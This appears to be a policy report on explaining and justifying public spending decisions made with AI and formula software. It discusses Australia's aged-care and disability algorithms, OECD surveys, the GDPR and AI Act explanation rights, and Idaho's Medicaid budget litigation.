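# Explaining public spending decisions made with AI

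## How AI systems take part in public spending

Public spending covers pensions, hospitals, roads, grants and everything else governments pay for. Deciding who gets how much has always involved calculation, and over the past decade or so governments have used software for a growing part of it. Some of this software is what people now usually call artificial intelligence, meaning machine-learning models, which find patterns in past data and apply them to new cases, and large language models such as ChatGPT, which read and write text. Some of it is much simpler and applies a fixed formula or a table of points to a completed form. This report covers both kinds because people whose support is reduced have the same questions about either.

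One question is how the software arrived at its figure, and computer scientists have built many tools for answering it. Another is whether the government's decision to act on the figure was lawful, fair and a good use of public money. That question is much older than computers, and the tools do not obviously help answer it.

### Who delegates what

Citizens elect a legislature and give it the power to spend the taxes they pay. The legislature approves sums for stated purposes and passes the laws that set who may receive them, and its members answer to voters for both. It leaves the detail to a ministry, which writes the rules, prepares the spending estimates and must report whether the money was used for the approved purposes. The ministry usually delegates each programme to an agency, which must show that it kept to the rules and the budget. An official in the agency decides each case and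 owes the recipient a lawful decision and, in many systems, reasons for it.

In the last and newest link in the chain of delegation, the official, or the agency on the official's behalf, leaves part of the judgement to a model built by a government team or an outside vendor. A vendor is accountable for whatever its contract specifies, but a model can't be held accountable, so a person further up the chain has to explain what it did.

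Australia's home-care programme for older people, Support at Home, has all of these links, and the last one has caused problems. Emails that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) released under freedom-of-information law set out the legal steps. An official called an assessment delegate approves a person's access to funded services under section 65 of the governing act and sets the person's classification level under section 78. The delegate must set the level using criteria, methods or procedures that the rules prescribe. In practice, an assessor interviews the older person and records the answers in a structured questionnaire, the Integrated Assessment Tool, which covers physical, cognitive and psychosocial needs. An algorithm then turns the answers into a funding level, as Open Forum's *Australia's aged care algorithm comes under fire* describes.

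Formally, the delegate decides. But the human assessors have to accept whatever outcome the tool generates, according to Brennan, Sacher and Santow (2026) in *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment*, a submission to the Australian Senate from a university technology institute. They count 834 requests for review by March 2026. In October the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against federal departments, called the department's handling of the system unreasonable. He doubted that the department understood, even then, the legal framework it had created, and he wanted the law changed so that assessors could override the algorithm, as Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions* reports. He also thought many of the outcomes were inappropriate. However, he did not assess whether the algorithm was clinically sound, as SocialMag's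 *Aide à domicile* (2026) points out, so his findings are much better evidence of who controlled the decisions than of how often the funding level was wrong.

Guardian Australia (2025) reported from an internal briefing that a computer program would generate support plans for participants in Australia's disability scheme, the NDIS, and that staff would have no discretion to amend them. In its notice *a new way of planning*, the NDIS promises that trained staff will always approve the plans. Both can be true, because an official can approve a plan without having any power to change it. It is hard to see how that official could defend the plan, except by saying that the program produced it.

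The bill that Brennan and colleagues wrote about would go further still. As it stood in May 2026, it would let the scheme's chief executive arrange for computer programs to exercise a discretion, make an evaluative judgement or form a state of mind. They knew of no precedent in Australian law for automating discretion so explicitly, although by 2024 Australian acts already had 46 provisions allowing a computer to make administrative decisions. Among other changes, they asked that any new provision make clear which officers are legally responsible. Parliament had passed new laws for the scheme by August (NDIS, 2026), but the clauses described here are from the May bill.

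The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, advises governments on budgeting. In an October 2025 presentation, it asked how anyone will define accountability "if, or when" algorithms make the decisions (OECD, 2025). That question already applies to Australian home care.

### Four kinds of system

What needs explaining depends a good deal on what goes into a system and what comes out.

A forecasting model uses past figures on spending, revenue, prices or population to make an estimate for a future period. Australia's Department of Veterans' Affairs, for instance, has a model that simulates each beneficiary's lifetime financial path, and uses the results to cost policies and prepare budget estimates. A forecast does not directly change anyone's payment, but it affects how much money people believe there is to divide, and a forecast that is too low can lead to a cut months later.

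A personal-budget formula calculates an amount of money or a funding level for one person from a record about them, typically an assessor's answers to a questionnaire. Examples include the Australian home-care algorithm and Idaho's budget tool for adults with developmental disabilities, which was litigated in federal court. An error affects an identifiable person, who can complain about it.

To use an optimiser, an analyst supplies the total sum available, a list of programmes or projects, an estimate of what each would achieve at different levels of funding, and any limits, such as keeping every programme at or above last year's level. The optimiser then searches for the division of the total that scores highest on a stated goal. Health ministries have used one called Optima HIV, with World Bank support, to work out how to split HIV budgets between treatment and various kinds of prevention.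 The goal has to be a quantity, such as infections averted or deaths averted. People choose it before the optimiser runs, and their choice can change the resulting budget.

The fourth kind is a language model that sorts or scores documents. It takes the text of a grant application or contract and a written instruction, and returns a label, score or ranking, often with a sentence or two of reasons. In the United States in 2025, staff looking for cuts used ChatGPT to pick out humanities grants for termination. The reasons make the model's output look like an explanation, but they may have nothing to do with how it produced the result.

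Programmes often combine several of these. For example, a forecast sets the total, a formula estimates each person's or town's need, and a further step divides the total according to those estimates.

### How far finance ministries have gone

The OECD's *Using Artificial Intelligence in Public Financial Management* (2025) sorts finance ministries' uses of AI into three groups. Task automation covers chores like data entry and form processing. Predictive AI forecasts spending or warns of fiscal risks. Prescriptive AI would recommend what to do, for example by suggesting an optimal allocation of the budget. According to the OECD, most ministries have concentrated on automation and prediction and have been cautious about prescriptive AI.

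Some governments use AI to sort and summarise budget information and to help with forecasting. Brazil's treasury uses a model to classify local governments' spending by function, which cut the work from 1,000 hours to 8 with an accuracy of about 97 per cent. France's finance ministry ran a language model over 5,400 parliamentary amendments to the 2024 budget. It summarised 94 per cent of them in ten minutes, with an error rate of 5 to 10 per cent. If that rate counts faulty summaries, there were roughly 250 to 500 of them, which matters little as long as an official still reads each amendment. *Getting to grips with AI* (Long, Botton and Nandakumar, 2025) reports that Turkey's finance ministry was training models to improve its cash-flow forecasts, with promising results in tests. Sweden has a tool for showing what drives a forecast of national output, and France has a model for detecting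 municipalities heading into financial trouble.

Systems that recommend spending are much harder to find. South Korea's financial management platform, dBrain+, perhaps comes closest, since it analyses fiscal data in real time and supplies indicators meant to support spending decisions. A footnote in the OECD paper mentions academic research suggesting that AI could target spending at several policy goals at once, but adds that nobody had yet identified a case of AI being used this way.

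The evidence for this picture of how ministries use AI is weaker than its repetition suggests. The April 2025 paper attributes it to "anecdotal evidence from OECD meetings". A later OECD chapter, *AI in public financial management*, makes the same claim without that caveat. Pattanayak, Rivero del Paso and colleagues (2026), in the International Monetary Fund technical note *Harnessing Emerging Digital Technologies toward a New Frontier of Public Financial Management*, keep the word "anecdotal" but cite the OECD for the point. The three documents therefore probably all rely on one set of conversations with officials.

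Pattanayak and colleagues report that in 2022 about 23 per cent of budget and accounting departments in OECD countries were using AI or robotic process automation, which is software that repeats routine clerical steps, and that a majority said they were considering it. The share using AI itself can be no higher than that, and the figure predates the spread of language models. In the same note, they treat AI agents that would check budget data and handle approvals as something governments could build, and they expect a radical overhaul of public finance systems to take 10 to 20 years.

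The OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026) is the best recent survey, covering 36 countries in 2023 and 2024. It covers government as a whole and does not report results for finance ministries separately. Of the 36 countries, 31 used AI in internal processes, but only 13 used it to support policymaking and 12 in oversight and accountability. Fifteen used generative AI to produce reports or summaries that inform decisions, and 11 audited AI systems after putting them into service. Neither Germany nor the United States took part, and the data predate both the American grant terminations and the November 2025 launch of the Australian home-care algorithm.

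The finding of caution is also limited because it describes finance ministries rather than the agencies that pay individuals. Among the systems used by those agencies, Australia's home-care algorithm goes further than what the OECD calls a prescriptive system, because the assessor cannot reject its recommendation. The OECD also classes software that applies a pre-determined rule as an older, "transaction-based" technology rather than as AI, so a count of AI projects can miss some of the systems that most directly affect people's money.

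### A town whose grant falls

The vocabulary is easiest to follow in an invented case. A ministry has €100 million a year to divide between towns for social care. A model predicts each town's need, and the ministry divides the money in proportion to those predictions. One town received €4 million last year but gets €3.75 million this year, and its mayor wants to know why.

An *explanation* is an account of how or why a system produced its output. Suppose the model is a weighted sum that adds €900 for every child under five and €2,000 for every resident over eighty. The town has 3,000 small children and 1,200 residents over eighty, so its predicted need is €2.7 million plus €2.4 million, or €5.1 million. The mayor can check this by hand. An *interpretable model* is one simple enough for someone to read its whole calculation directly.

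The ministry could instead have trained a model that averages the answers of several hundred decision trees, each a branching series of questions about the town. No one could follow that model by reading it. An analyst would have to run a second procedure, such as changing the number of elderly residents in the data and measuring how far the prediction moved. An explanation computed afterwards in this way, for a model that people cannot read directly, is called a *post-hoc explanation*. It can misdescribe the model, a risk that doesn't arise with the weighted sum because people can read the calculation itself.

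Explanations also differ in how much they cover. A *global explanation* describes how a model behaves across all the cases it handles, for instance that the number of residents over eighty affects its predictions more than any other input. A *local explanation* describes why the model gave a particular output for one case. For this town, a local explanation might be that the prediction has risen by €100,000 since last year because fifty more residents are over eighty.

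Went up, that is. Last year's predicted need was €5.0 million and this year's is €5.1 million, and the grant fell all the same. Everything the mayor has heard so far is about the *predictor*, the part of the system that estimates need, and the cause of the cut is somewhere else. It is in the *allocation rule*, the step that turns predictions or scores into amounts of money under a fixed budget. With a fund of B and a predicted need of n for each town, the rule here is

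grant = B × (the town's n) ÷ (the sum of n over all towns).

Last year the towns' predicted needs added up to €125 million. The town's own need was €5.0 million, so it got €4 million from the €100 million fund (100 × 5.0 ÷ 125). This year its need rose to €5.1 million, but other towns' populations aged faster and the total rose to €136 million, so it got €3.75 million (100 × 5.1 ÷ 136). The fund covered 80 cents of each euro of predicted need last year and covers about 73.5 cents this year.

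The ministry could have used the same predictor with a different rule. If no town could lose more than 2 per cent in a year, this town would receive €3.92 million, and the other towns would receive less to make up the difference. If the ministry paid the neediest towns in full until the money ran out, this town might receive the whole €5.1 million or nothing. Studying the predictor would not reveal which rule the ministry was using.

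Actual systems are divided in much the same way. The Australian home-care programme uses one algorithm to set a person's level of funding and another to set their priority in the queue, according to SocialMag. One family complained to the Ombudsman that their mother, who has a progressive neurological illness, faced a wait of ten to eleven months despite considerable needs. Her assessed level might have been right. Her wait depends on her priority, who else is in the queue and how many places the budget pays for, so an explanation of her level would not address the family's complaint.

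Once the mayor has both the prediction and the rule, the explanation is complete, but the mayor may still object. Perhaps the act never allowed the ministry to count only the very young and the very old. Perhaps €2,000 is too little for an eighty-year-old in a mountain village, or the money would do more good in a different programme. To answer these objections, the ministry needs a *justification*, meaning reasons that show the decision is lawful, fair and a proper use of public money. Long and colleagues wrote in April 2025 that even the most advanced generative models were not explainable enough to meet legal or customary standards of reasoned decision-making. Models have improved a great deal since, but the mayor's objections would apply even to the weighted sum, which is fully transparent.

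## What has to be justified, to whom and why

The ministry in the example could tell the mayor that it owes no justification because it applied the same published formula to every town. There are several arguments against that answer. They require different kinds of reasons, so a ministry that meets one requirement may still fail another.

### Where the duty comes from

The oldest argument for justifying spending concerns whose money it is. The ministry spends taxes under a mandate from the legislature, and nobody who handles the money after that has a right to spend it any other way. The ministry therefore has to cite the act and the approved sum, and show that the act allowed it to consider the factors it used. If the act told the ministry to consider disability as well as age, even a perfect account of how the model weighs small children against residents over eighty would not show that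 the ministry had followed the act. American disputes over cancelled grants often depend on this kind of limit on an agency's authority.

Loi and Spielkamp (2021), in *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations*, describe an accountable official as one who is responsible for a choice, and is able and willing to reveal the reasons for it to someone entitled to ask. Most accounts add that the official must face some sanction, which can be as mild as blame. Loi and Spielkamp think accountability matters partly because it improves decisions, but they also argue for it on grounds that do not depend on results. Suppose a company supplies a government with software for high-stakes decisions about the public. The company's chief executive is a better social thinker than anyone in the government, and has built in sounder principles than the government asked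 for. The officials do not understand the software well enough to notice, and the community ends up better off. If self-government includes the government answering to the people it governs, something has still gone wrong, because nobody the citizens elected chose those principles. Good results alone would therefore not fulfil the ministry's duty to be accountable.

More practically, recipients need reasons so that they can find mistakes. Suppose the population register missed a hundred residents over eighty in the mayor's town, who had all moved into a new care home. Counting them would add €200,000 to the town's predicted need and raise its grant from €3.75 million to about €3.89 million. The mayor can catch the error only if the ministry reveals, while an appeal is still possible, that it counted 1,200 residents over eighty. The mayor might also accept every figure but dispute the €2,000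 that the formula allows for each of these residents. The ministry then has to explain where the €2,000 came from, which might be a survey of actual care costs or a guess from 2009 that nobody has updated. American courts use due process to protect this interest in contesting a decision, and Australian law uses rights of review.

Legislators, unlike recipients, can change the rule, so they need more general reasons. A 2 per cent cap on losses would have given the town €170,000 more than it got, at the expense of other towns. Leaving the cap out was a choice about who should bear the cost of an ageing population. The legislature can reverse that choice only if it knows the ministry made one. Accurate letters to every mayor in the country would not be enough, because each would describe one town's figures with the rule taken as given. The legislature needs the objective, the weights, the options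 the ministry rejected, and a list of who gained and who lost.

Auditors want evidence more than reasons. They test whether payments were legal and whether the ministry would have achieved more by spending the same money differently. They need the data, the model version in use at the time, the approvals and the results, in the detail their professional standards require. Loi and Spielkamp treat auditing as an indirect form of public accountability, in which auditors examine on the public's behalf what the public does not see. They compared 16 guideline documents on AI in the public sector with their own account. Some described processes that amount to auditing, but Loi and Spielkamp thought the debate needed more clarity about what entitles auditors to look and what an audit is for.

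Delegating part of the judgement to software makes all of this harder, even when the software is simple. Loi and Spielkamp describe a public official who ranks job applicants with a rating tool. She is poorly trained, her managers want her to use the tool for every vacancy, and she has no time to do anything else. If an applicant asks for her reasons, she can truthfully reply that the tool seemed the fairest and most accurate method available. But the tool was unsuited to that post, so no reasonable applicant should accept her answer, even though she has hidden nothing. Sanctioning her would not fix the problem, because her managers set the training and the time limits, and they may owe the applicant no explanation. Australia's home-care assessors are in a worse position because they must accept the outcome even when they can see that it is wrong.

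### Who asks which question

The mayor, an opposition politician and a judge could all ask why the town's grant fell, and each would need a different answer. The table sets out roughly what would satisfy each audience. Legal systems differ, especially in what a court will examine.

| Audience | Was it authorised? | Why this amount? | Why this and not that? | Who decided? | Did it work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
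| Recipient | The rule that permits the change | The facts on file, the calculation, and what changed since last time | Which different facts would have led to a different amount | An official with the power to correct it, and a route of appeal | Whether the support meets the need |
| Refused applicant | The eligibility rule or published criterion | The score and the cut-off | How the application compared with ones that succeeded | Who scored it, and whether a person read it | Seldom relevant to the refusal |
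| Citizen or legislator | The act and the sum approved under it | The total, and the rule for dividing it | Why this objective, who lost by it, and what else the ministry considered | The minister or agency head who answers for it | Results against what the government promised |
| Auditor | A legal basis for each payment tested | Data and settings complete enough to recalculate it | Evidence on the alternatives, from before the decision | Records of approvals and overrides | Results and costs, compared with a likely alternative |
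| Court | The limits of the power, and the factors the law allows | The reasons the agency had at the time | Whether the choice was rational and even-handed | Whether the person named in the law really exercised the power | Rarely its business |

Someone who studied the model could fill in the column on amounts and some entries on alternatives, but the rest would have to come from statutes, minutes, contracts and results. The question of who decided is harder to answer than it looks, as Australia's home-care programme shows.

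The refused applicant's question about alternatives is also awkward because an honest answer would describe somebody else's application, which may contain personal data or a rival's plans. Agencies can partly answer it by publishing the cut-off score and an anonymous description of a typical successful case. Whether that is enough depends on how far the scoring relied on judgement. An applicant who scored 61 against a cut-off of 62 will want to know why they did not get one more point.

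### Objections

Human officials are often bad at explaining themselves, and some philosophers think this undermines the demand that software should do better. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) accept that transparency and explainability are important, but they review evidence that much human decision-making also has serious transparency problems. They worry that people hold automated decisions to an unrealistic standard because they overestimate how transparent humans are. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, reduces the argument to two premises. The first is that opaque AI decision-makers are at least as transparent as human ones. The second is that, if they are, it is a mistake to worry that opaque AI should be more transparent.

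The claim that AI is no more opaque than people is plausible if it is about mental processes. No caseworker can report what went on in her brain, and the reason she sincerely gives for refusing a claim may have had little to do with her decision. But courts can test her reasons without knowing anything about her psychology, by asking which facts she relied on and which rule she applied, and then checking the file. The argument is therefore a good reply to anyone who demands a complete account of a model's inner workings, but a weak one to someone who wants the decision justified. A private firm that rejects a job applicant without giving a reason is also a poor comparison, because it isn't spending taxes under a mandate.

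Equal transparency would probably not be enough either. A caseworker with odd views about mountain villages affects only her own cases, and a colleague or an appeal may correct her, whereas a formula with the same views built into it affects every village in the country at once. Software is also far easier to experiment on, because an analyst can rerun a model a thousand times with one input changed, which nobody can do with a caseworker. Where checking is easy and a mistake would spread widely, it seems reasonable to ask for more transparency. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, also defend a double standard, and identify two kinds of situation in which they think algorithms should be more transparent than people. The objection to double standards is still a useful warning against comparing a model with an ideal official who never existed. If the old system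 sent out refusals with no usable reasons, a model that does slightly better is an improvement, though it may still fall short of what the law requires.

A different objection is that people are owed reasons, but the mechanism can stay private. Karl and Jenny de Fine Licht argued in 2020 that a limited form of transparency, focused on justifications, may be enough for the public to see AI decisions as legitimate, and that it avoids the harms of full disclosure. This seems right for most citizens, because few want to read code and they would learn more from a clear statement of the objective, the weights and who loses out.

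However, the de Fine Lichts were asking whether people will *perceive* a decision as legitimate, and people can be content with a bad decision because its stated purpose is good. Suppose the ministry announces that it funds need, and trains its model on what each town spent in the past. Rich towns have always spent more, so the model will rate them as needier. The ministry may be sincere, and only someone with access to the model and its data could discover that the spending doesn't match its objective. A ministry can therefore reasonably withhold the mechanism from the public only if someone independent can see it. Recipients also need more than the general rationale, because the mayor could not have learned about the hundred missing residents from a statement of objectives.

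*Algorithmic decision-making based on machine learning from big data* examines several drawbacks of full transparency. Publishing datasets can expose private information, disclosing an algorithm encourages people to game it, and companies may lose their competitive edge. Transparency may also add little accountability, because sophisticated algorithms are usually opaque even to people who can inspect them. This last point is true of a model that averages several hundred decision trees, since printing out the trees would not help the mayor. Privacy is a good reason not to publish the records behind a model, but it doesn't justify an agency refusing to show people their own records.

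The risk of gaming depends on the input. A town can't inflate its number of eighty-year-olds. But if the formula rewarded past spending on social care, a town could relabel some of its other spending as social care, and would learn from the published formula that this was worth doing. Even then, secrecy offers little protection. Large towns with consultants will work out what the formula rewards before small ones do, so secrecy may shift the advantage to towns that can afford to study it. Replacing an input that towns can fake would be better than hiding the formula. The gaming objection is strongest for rules that select claims for fraud checks, because a person who knows the trigger can avoid it. An agency can describe those rules in general terms and show the details to an auditor. A secret rule that sets how much an honest claimant receives is much harder to defend.

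Trade secrets raise a further difficulty, because the agency itself may not know what the vendor is protecting. Loi and Spielkamp point out that answerability is only formal if the public can demand answers from the administrator but not from the developer. Before it buys, an agency can write access for itself, its auditors and the courts into the contract. If it signs without those terms, it is in a weak position to get access later. In a case that began with a phone contract for €10 a month, the EU's highest court had to decide how far trade secrets can limit what a person learns.

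### What the GDPR entitles a person to know

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if the person has given explicit consent, or if EU or national law authorises the decision and provides suitable safeguards. In cases of contract or consent, the GDPR itself guarantees that the person can get a human to intervene, give their own view and contest the decision. Decisions about benefits will usually be authorised by a law, so the details of the protection depend on that law.

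Under Article 15(1)(h), a person who asks must be told that an automated decision of this kind exists, and must receive "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the decision's significance and likely consequences.

In the *SCHUFA* case of 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) made it harder for an agency to avoid the word "solely" by having an official sign every decision. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that, under the ruling, a credit score is itself an automated decision where a third party "draws strongly" on it to begin, carry out or end a contract with the person. An official who has no power to alter a formula's result draws on it about as strongly as anyone can. *SCHUFA* was about contracts, though, so applying it to public benefits requires a further inference, but a fairly small one.

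The same court ruled on the phone contract in February 2025. An Austrian mobile operator had turned down a customer, whom the judgment calls CK, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her as not creditworthy. The agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". It also sent her a score that showed very good credit standing. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the agency had failed to give her meaningful information or a proper reason for withholding it. The agency disclosed nothing more. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the agency had already done enough, so CK went back to court.

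The Vienna court appointed an expert to work out what she should receive. The expert's list included the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value the agency had assigned to her on each factor, and the intervals within which different data got the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to give her a list of scores the same rule had produced in the six months before and the six months after hers, so that she could check this information. The Vienna court then asked the CJEU whether EU law required this much disclosure.

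In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that CK had a genuine right to an explanation of how the mechanism worked and of the result it gave in her case. The agency had to explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data, so a description of how such assessments usually work would not be enough. The court derived this right from its purpose of letting people respond to and contest automated decisions, which they can't do effectively without understanding the reasons. Its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), likewise says that the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision.

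This purpose is also why handing over the formula is not enough. The GDPR requires information in a concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form, and the court thought that neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would meet that test. A company also cannot plead that its calculation is too complicated to explain. CK has to be able to understand which of her personal data were used in the decision. The court suggested that, for profiling like hers, it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have led to a different result. Computer scientists call this a *counterfactual explanation*, a statement of what would have had to differ for the outcome to change. For a care allowance, the explanation might be that one more point for mobility would have put the claimant in the next band, which pays €180 more a month.

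The court was discussing complex formulas, so the ruling should not stop an agency from showing people a simple one. If a benefit is the sum of two amounts, the clearest explanation may well be that sum with the claimant's own figures in it.

The CJEU left it to the Vienna court to establish why the score contradicted the refusal. If the phone company had relied on a different profile, CK was entitled to see that profile and to have the agency explain how it had produced it. A public agency that explains one calculation to recipients but pays them according to another would face the same problem.

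The CJEU also held that a company that believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's data must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in that case and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally denied access where it would compromise a trade secret, but the CJEU ruled that a member state can't fix the outcome in advance. A vendor's trade secrets can therefore limit what a recipient learns, but the vendor must still disclose them to the authority or court.

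All this explains a decision without justifying it. CK could learn which of her data counted and how, but Article 15(1)(h) does not oblige anyone to show that those data *should* count or that the threshold is fair. It is also unclear how far the right would extend to the allocation rule. If a disabled person's budget fell only because the fund had to cover more people, her own data would have played no part in the change. She could argue that dividing the fund is part of the procedure that led to her amount. That seems the better view, but the judgment concerned a credit score, which involves no fixed fund, and does not address the point.

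The wording of the GDPR may change. The European Commission proposed amendments in November 2025, and they were still under negotiation when White & Case published *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

### What Article 86 adds, and when

Article 86 of the EU's 2024 AI Act contains a second right to an explanation. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on output from certain high-risk AI systems, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person who considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then give that person clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role in the procedure and of "the main elements of the decision taken".

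This right is wider than the GDPR's in one way that matters for public spending, because it covers decisions that an official makes with the help of a model, even if the official has a real choice. It also comes closer to requiring a justification. An agency could hardly describe the main elements of a refusal without saying which rule it applied and which facts it accepted, but it would not have to show that the rule was fair or the spending worthwhile. Article 86 applies only to the extent that other EU law does not already provide the same right, so the GDPR will probably remain the main source of rights for fully automated decisions.

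It covers the systems in Annex III of the act, a list of high-risk uses, except those under point 2. Point 5(a) includes AI that public authorities use to evaluate people's eligibility for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) defines eligibility to include the level of a benefit as well as whether someone gets it. One example is a system that decides how to share limited home-care hours among eligible people, which is an allocation rule rather than an assessment of need. A system counts as high-risk even if it only evaluates eligibility and someone else decides whether to grant the benefit. Tax remission does not count as a benefit for this purpose, even though it may support people financially.

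According to McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight* (2026), the draft would allow exemptions for AI that translates applications or summarises medical reports for a case handler. No exemption is available where the system profiles people, as many benefit systems do. The treatment of summaries is a little worrying, because a summary that leaves out a diagnosis can deprive someone of a benefit just as a low score can.

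The AI Act may also not cover simple formulas, such as a fixed table of points. It applies only to systems that infer from their inputs how to generate outputs, and the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) state that not every automated decision-making system does this. The GDPR can still apply to such formulas, because it covers automated processing of personal data whether or not the system counts as AI. The guidelines are drafts, and even the final version will not be binding, since only the CJEU can give an authoritative interpretation.

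It is hard to say when Article 86 starts to apply. The general date in the EU AI Act's *Article 113* is 2 August 2026, and Article 86 is not among the exceptions. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the act in July, left Article 86 unchanged. The right therefore formally exists already, but it concerns only high-risk systems, and the amendment postponed the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk until 2 December 2027, as Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) sets out.

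The amended Article 111(2) makes it hard to argue that a person refused a benefit by a system listed in Annex III need not wait for the classification rules because anyone can already read the list. Apart from its prohibitions, the act applies to operators of high-risk systems already on the market or in service before the December 2027 date only if the design changes significantly from then on. Operators of systems intended for public authorities must also comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes. On a plain reading, a benefits agency that began using a system in 2025 and leaves it unchanged does not have to give anyone an explanation under Article 86 until August 2030, while an agency that brings in an entirely new system in 2028 would have to do so from the first day.

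### Whether a town has these rights

Neither right seems to help the mayor. The GDPR protects natural persons, meaning individual human beings, so it does not cover a town, and its right of access belongs to the person the data are about. The ministry's formula uses the number of residents over eighty, which is a statistic about the town, not a decision about any of the people counted.

Article 86 is less clear at first sight, because it refers to "any affected person" without the word "natural". A charity that lost a grant might argue that it is a legal person and also has some fundamental rights, such as the right to a fair trial. But the act defines those who use AI as natural or legal persons, public authorities, agencies or other bodies, so its drafters could have named organisations in Article 86 too if they had meant to include them.

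The charity would probably never get to have that argument, because Article 86 applies only to systems listed in Annex III, and point 5(a) of the annex is about the eligibility of *natural persons* for benefits and services. That point does not cover a system that divides a care fund between towns or picks programmes to cut, however a court reads the word "person". Similarly, the European Commission does not treat software that evaluates tenders as high-risk merely because a sole trader might submit a bid, unless the software in effect evaluates the trader instead of the proposal. By analogy, a model that scores research proposals would probably not be covered even where the applicant is one person, but a model that scores the applicant's career might be.

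People who live in the town are not much better off. Suppose the grant falls and the town uses an AI system to cut an elderly woman's home-care hours. Her rights under the GDPR or Article 86 would be against the town, which could explain how it assessed her and divided the hours it could afford, but not why the ministry sent it less money. The ministry made no decision about her that she could ask it to explain. So neither she nor the mayor can use the GDPR or Article 86 to find out why the town lost €250,000. The mayor can instead try national administrative law, which may require the ministry to give reasons, or ask a member of parliament to question the minister.

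## Formulas that set personal budgets

People whose own support falls are better placed than the mayor, because the decision is about them and the law usually lets them appeal. Many of them also face one of the simplest systems a government can use, a questionnaire that assigns an amount of money to each answer and adds up the amounts. If being able to read a calculation were enough to show that a decision was justified, it should be enough for personal budgets.

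### The case for readable models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for interpretable models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). The usual alternative is a complex model with a post-hoc explanation, which she thinks is bound to be wrong for some people. An explanation that matched the model in every case could replace it, so the agency wouldn't need the original. If the explanation matches in only nine cases out of ten, one person in ten gets a wrong account of how the model reached its result.

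Rudin also argues that agencies do not have to give up accuracy to get a model they can read. When the data are well-prepared tables of meaningful facts, such as ages and numbers of previous offences, she finds little difference in accuracy between complex and simple models. Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to judge whether a defendant will reoffend. It can draw on more than a hundred facts about a person, and its maker keeps the formula secret. In data from one Florida county, three short rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted rearrest about as well. She therefore proposes that nobody should use an opaque model for a high-stakes decision if a readable one performs equally well.

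The argument for choosing a simple model when it performs as well as a complex one suits personal budgets, since the inputs are mostly ticks on a form. But the performance of a budget model is hard to judge. A prediction of rearrest can eventually be checked, whereas nobody ever observes the correct budget for a disabled person. An agency that builds a budget model usually has only its records of past spending, so an "accurate" model is one that reproduces what the agency used to pay. If a simple formula does this as well as a complex one, the agency should choose the simple one, but matching past spending doesn't show that either formula sets budgets high enough.

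Readable models are also not necessarily easier for people to understand. Bell and colleagues tested this in *It's Just Not That Simple* (2022), using readable and opaque models for two public-policy problems. They measured whether people could anticipate a model's output and identify its most important input, and how well people felt they understood the model. The readable models did not score higher on these measures, and there was no direct trade-off between accuracy and explainability. Bell and colleagues suggest that readable models are less explainable than their advocates suppose, and that extra information about a model can confuse people and make them do worse.

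So an agency can't assume that people will understand a formula it publishes. But the study is weaker evidence against using readable formulas for budgets, because a recipient can spot an error in her own calculation without understanding the model in general. For example, she can find the line about mobility and see that the assessor ticked the wrong box. A post-hoc summary might not include that line.

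### Idaho's budget tool

The best evidence on how a readable formula works in practice comes from Idaho, where adults with developmental disabilities have been in court over such a formula since January 2012. They qualify for long-term institutional care but choose to live at home or in the community. Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people on low incomes, pays for their support up to an annual budget set by the formula.

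The US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) describes how the state set that budget. An assessor visited the person, along with a relative or guardian, and filled in an inventory of about six pages. For toileting, the choices were independent, supervision, assistance and total support. The assessor then copied the answers into a computer form, and the state's software attached a dollar amount to each one:

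budget = constant + the sum of the amounts for all the answers.

Some of the amounts are negative. For one claimant, K.C., the calculation for 2011 to 2012 included these steps:

| Step | Amount | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | $24,476.75 | $24,476.75 |
| Age | −$3,190.68 | $21,286.07 |
| Living situation | +$8,881.87 | $30,167.94 |

Other additions and subtractions led to her final budget. With the full list of amounts, K.C. could check the whole calculation by hand. She could also produce her own counterfactual explanations by changing an answer and adding up the amounts again.

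The ACLU of Idaho, which represents the claimants in *K.W. v. Armstrong*, says on its page about the case that the state called its reasons for the cuts to personal budgets "trade secrets" and refused to disclose the formula. The claimants had to get a court order to see it. Even a model simple enough for anyone to read can be kept secret, which arguments about opaque machine learning tend to overlook.

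### Why the notices failed

The claimants relied on the US Constitution's guarantee that a state will not take a person's property without due process of law. The courts accepted that the claimants had a property interest in their benefits, so the state had to tell them why it was cutting their budgets and give them a fair chance to respond.

Idaho argued that merely calculating a lower budget did not trigger a right to a hearing. In 2015 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, disagreed because a lower budget meant a reduction in covered services, according to Willamette Law Online's summary of *K.W. v. Armstrong*. The district court had already restored the claimants' budgets to their level before July 2011 and barred the state from reducing them until it sent court-approved notices.

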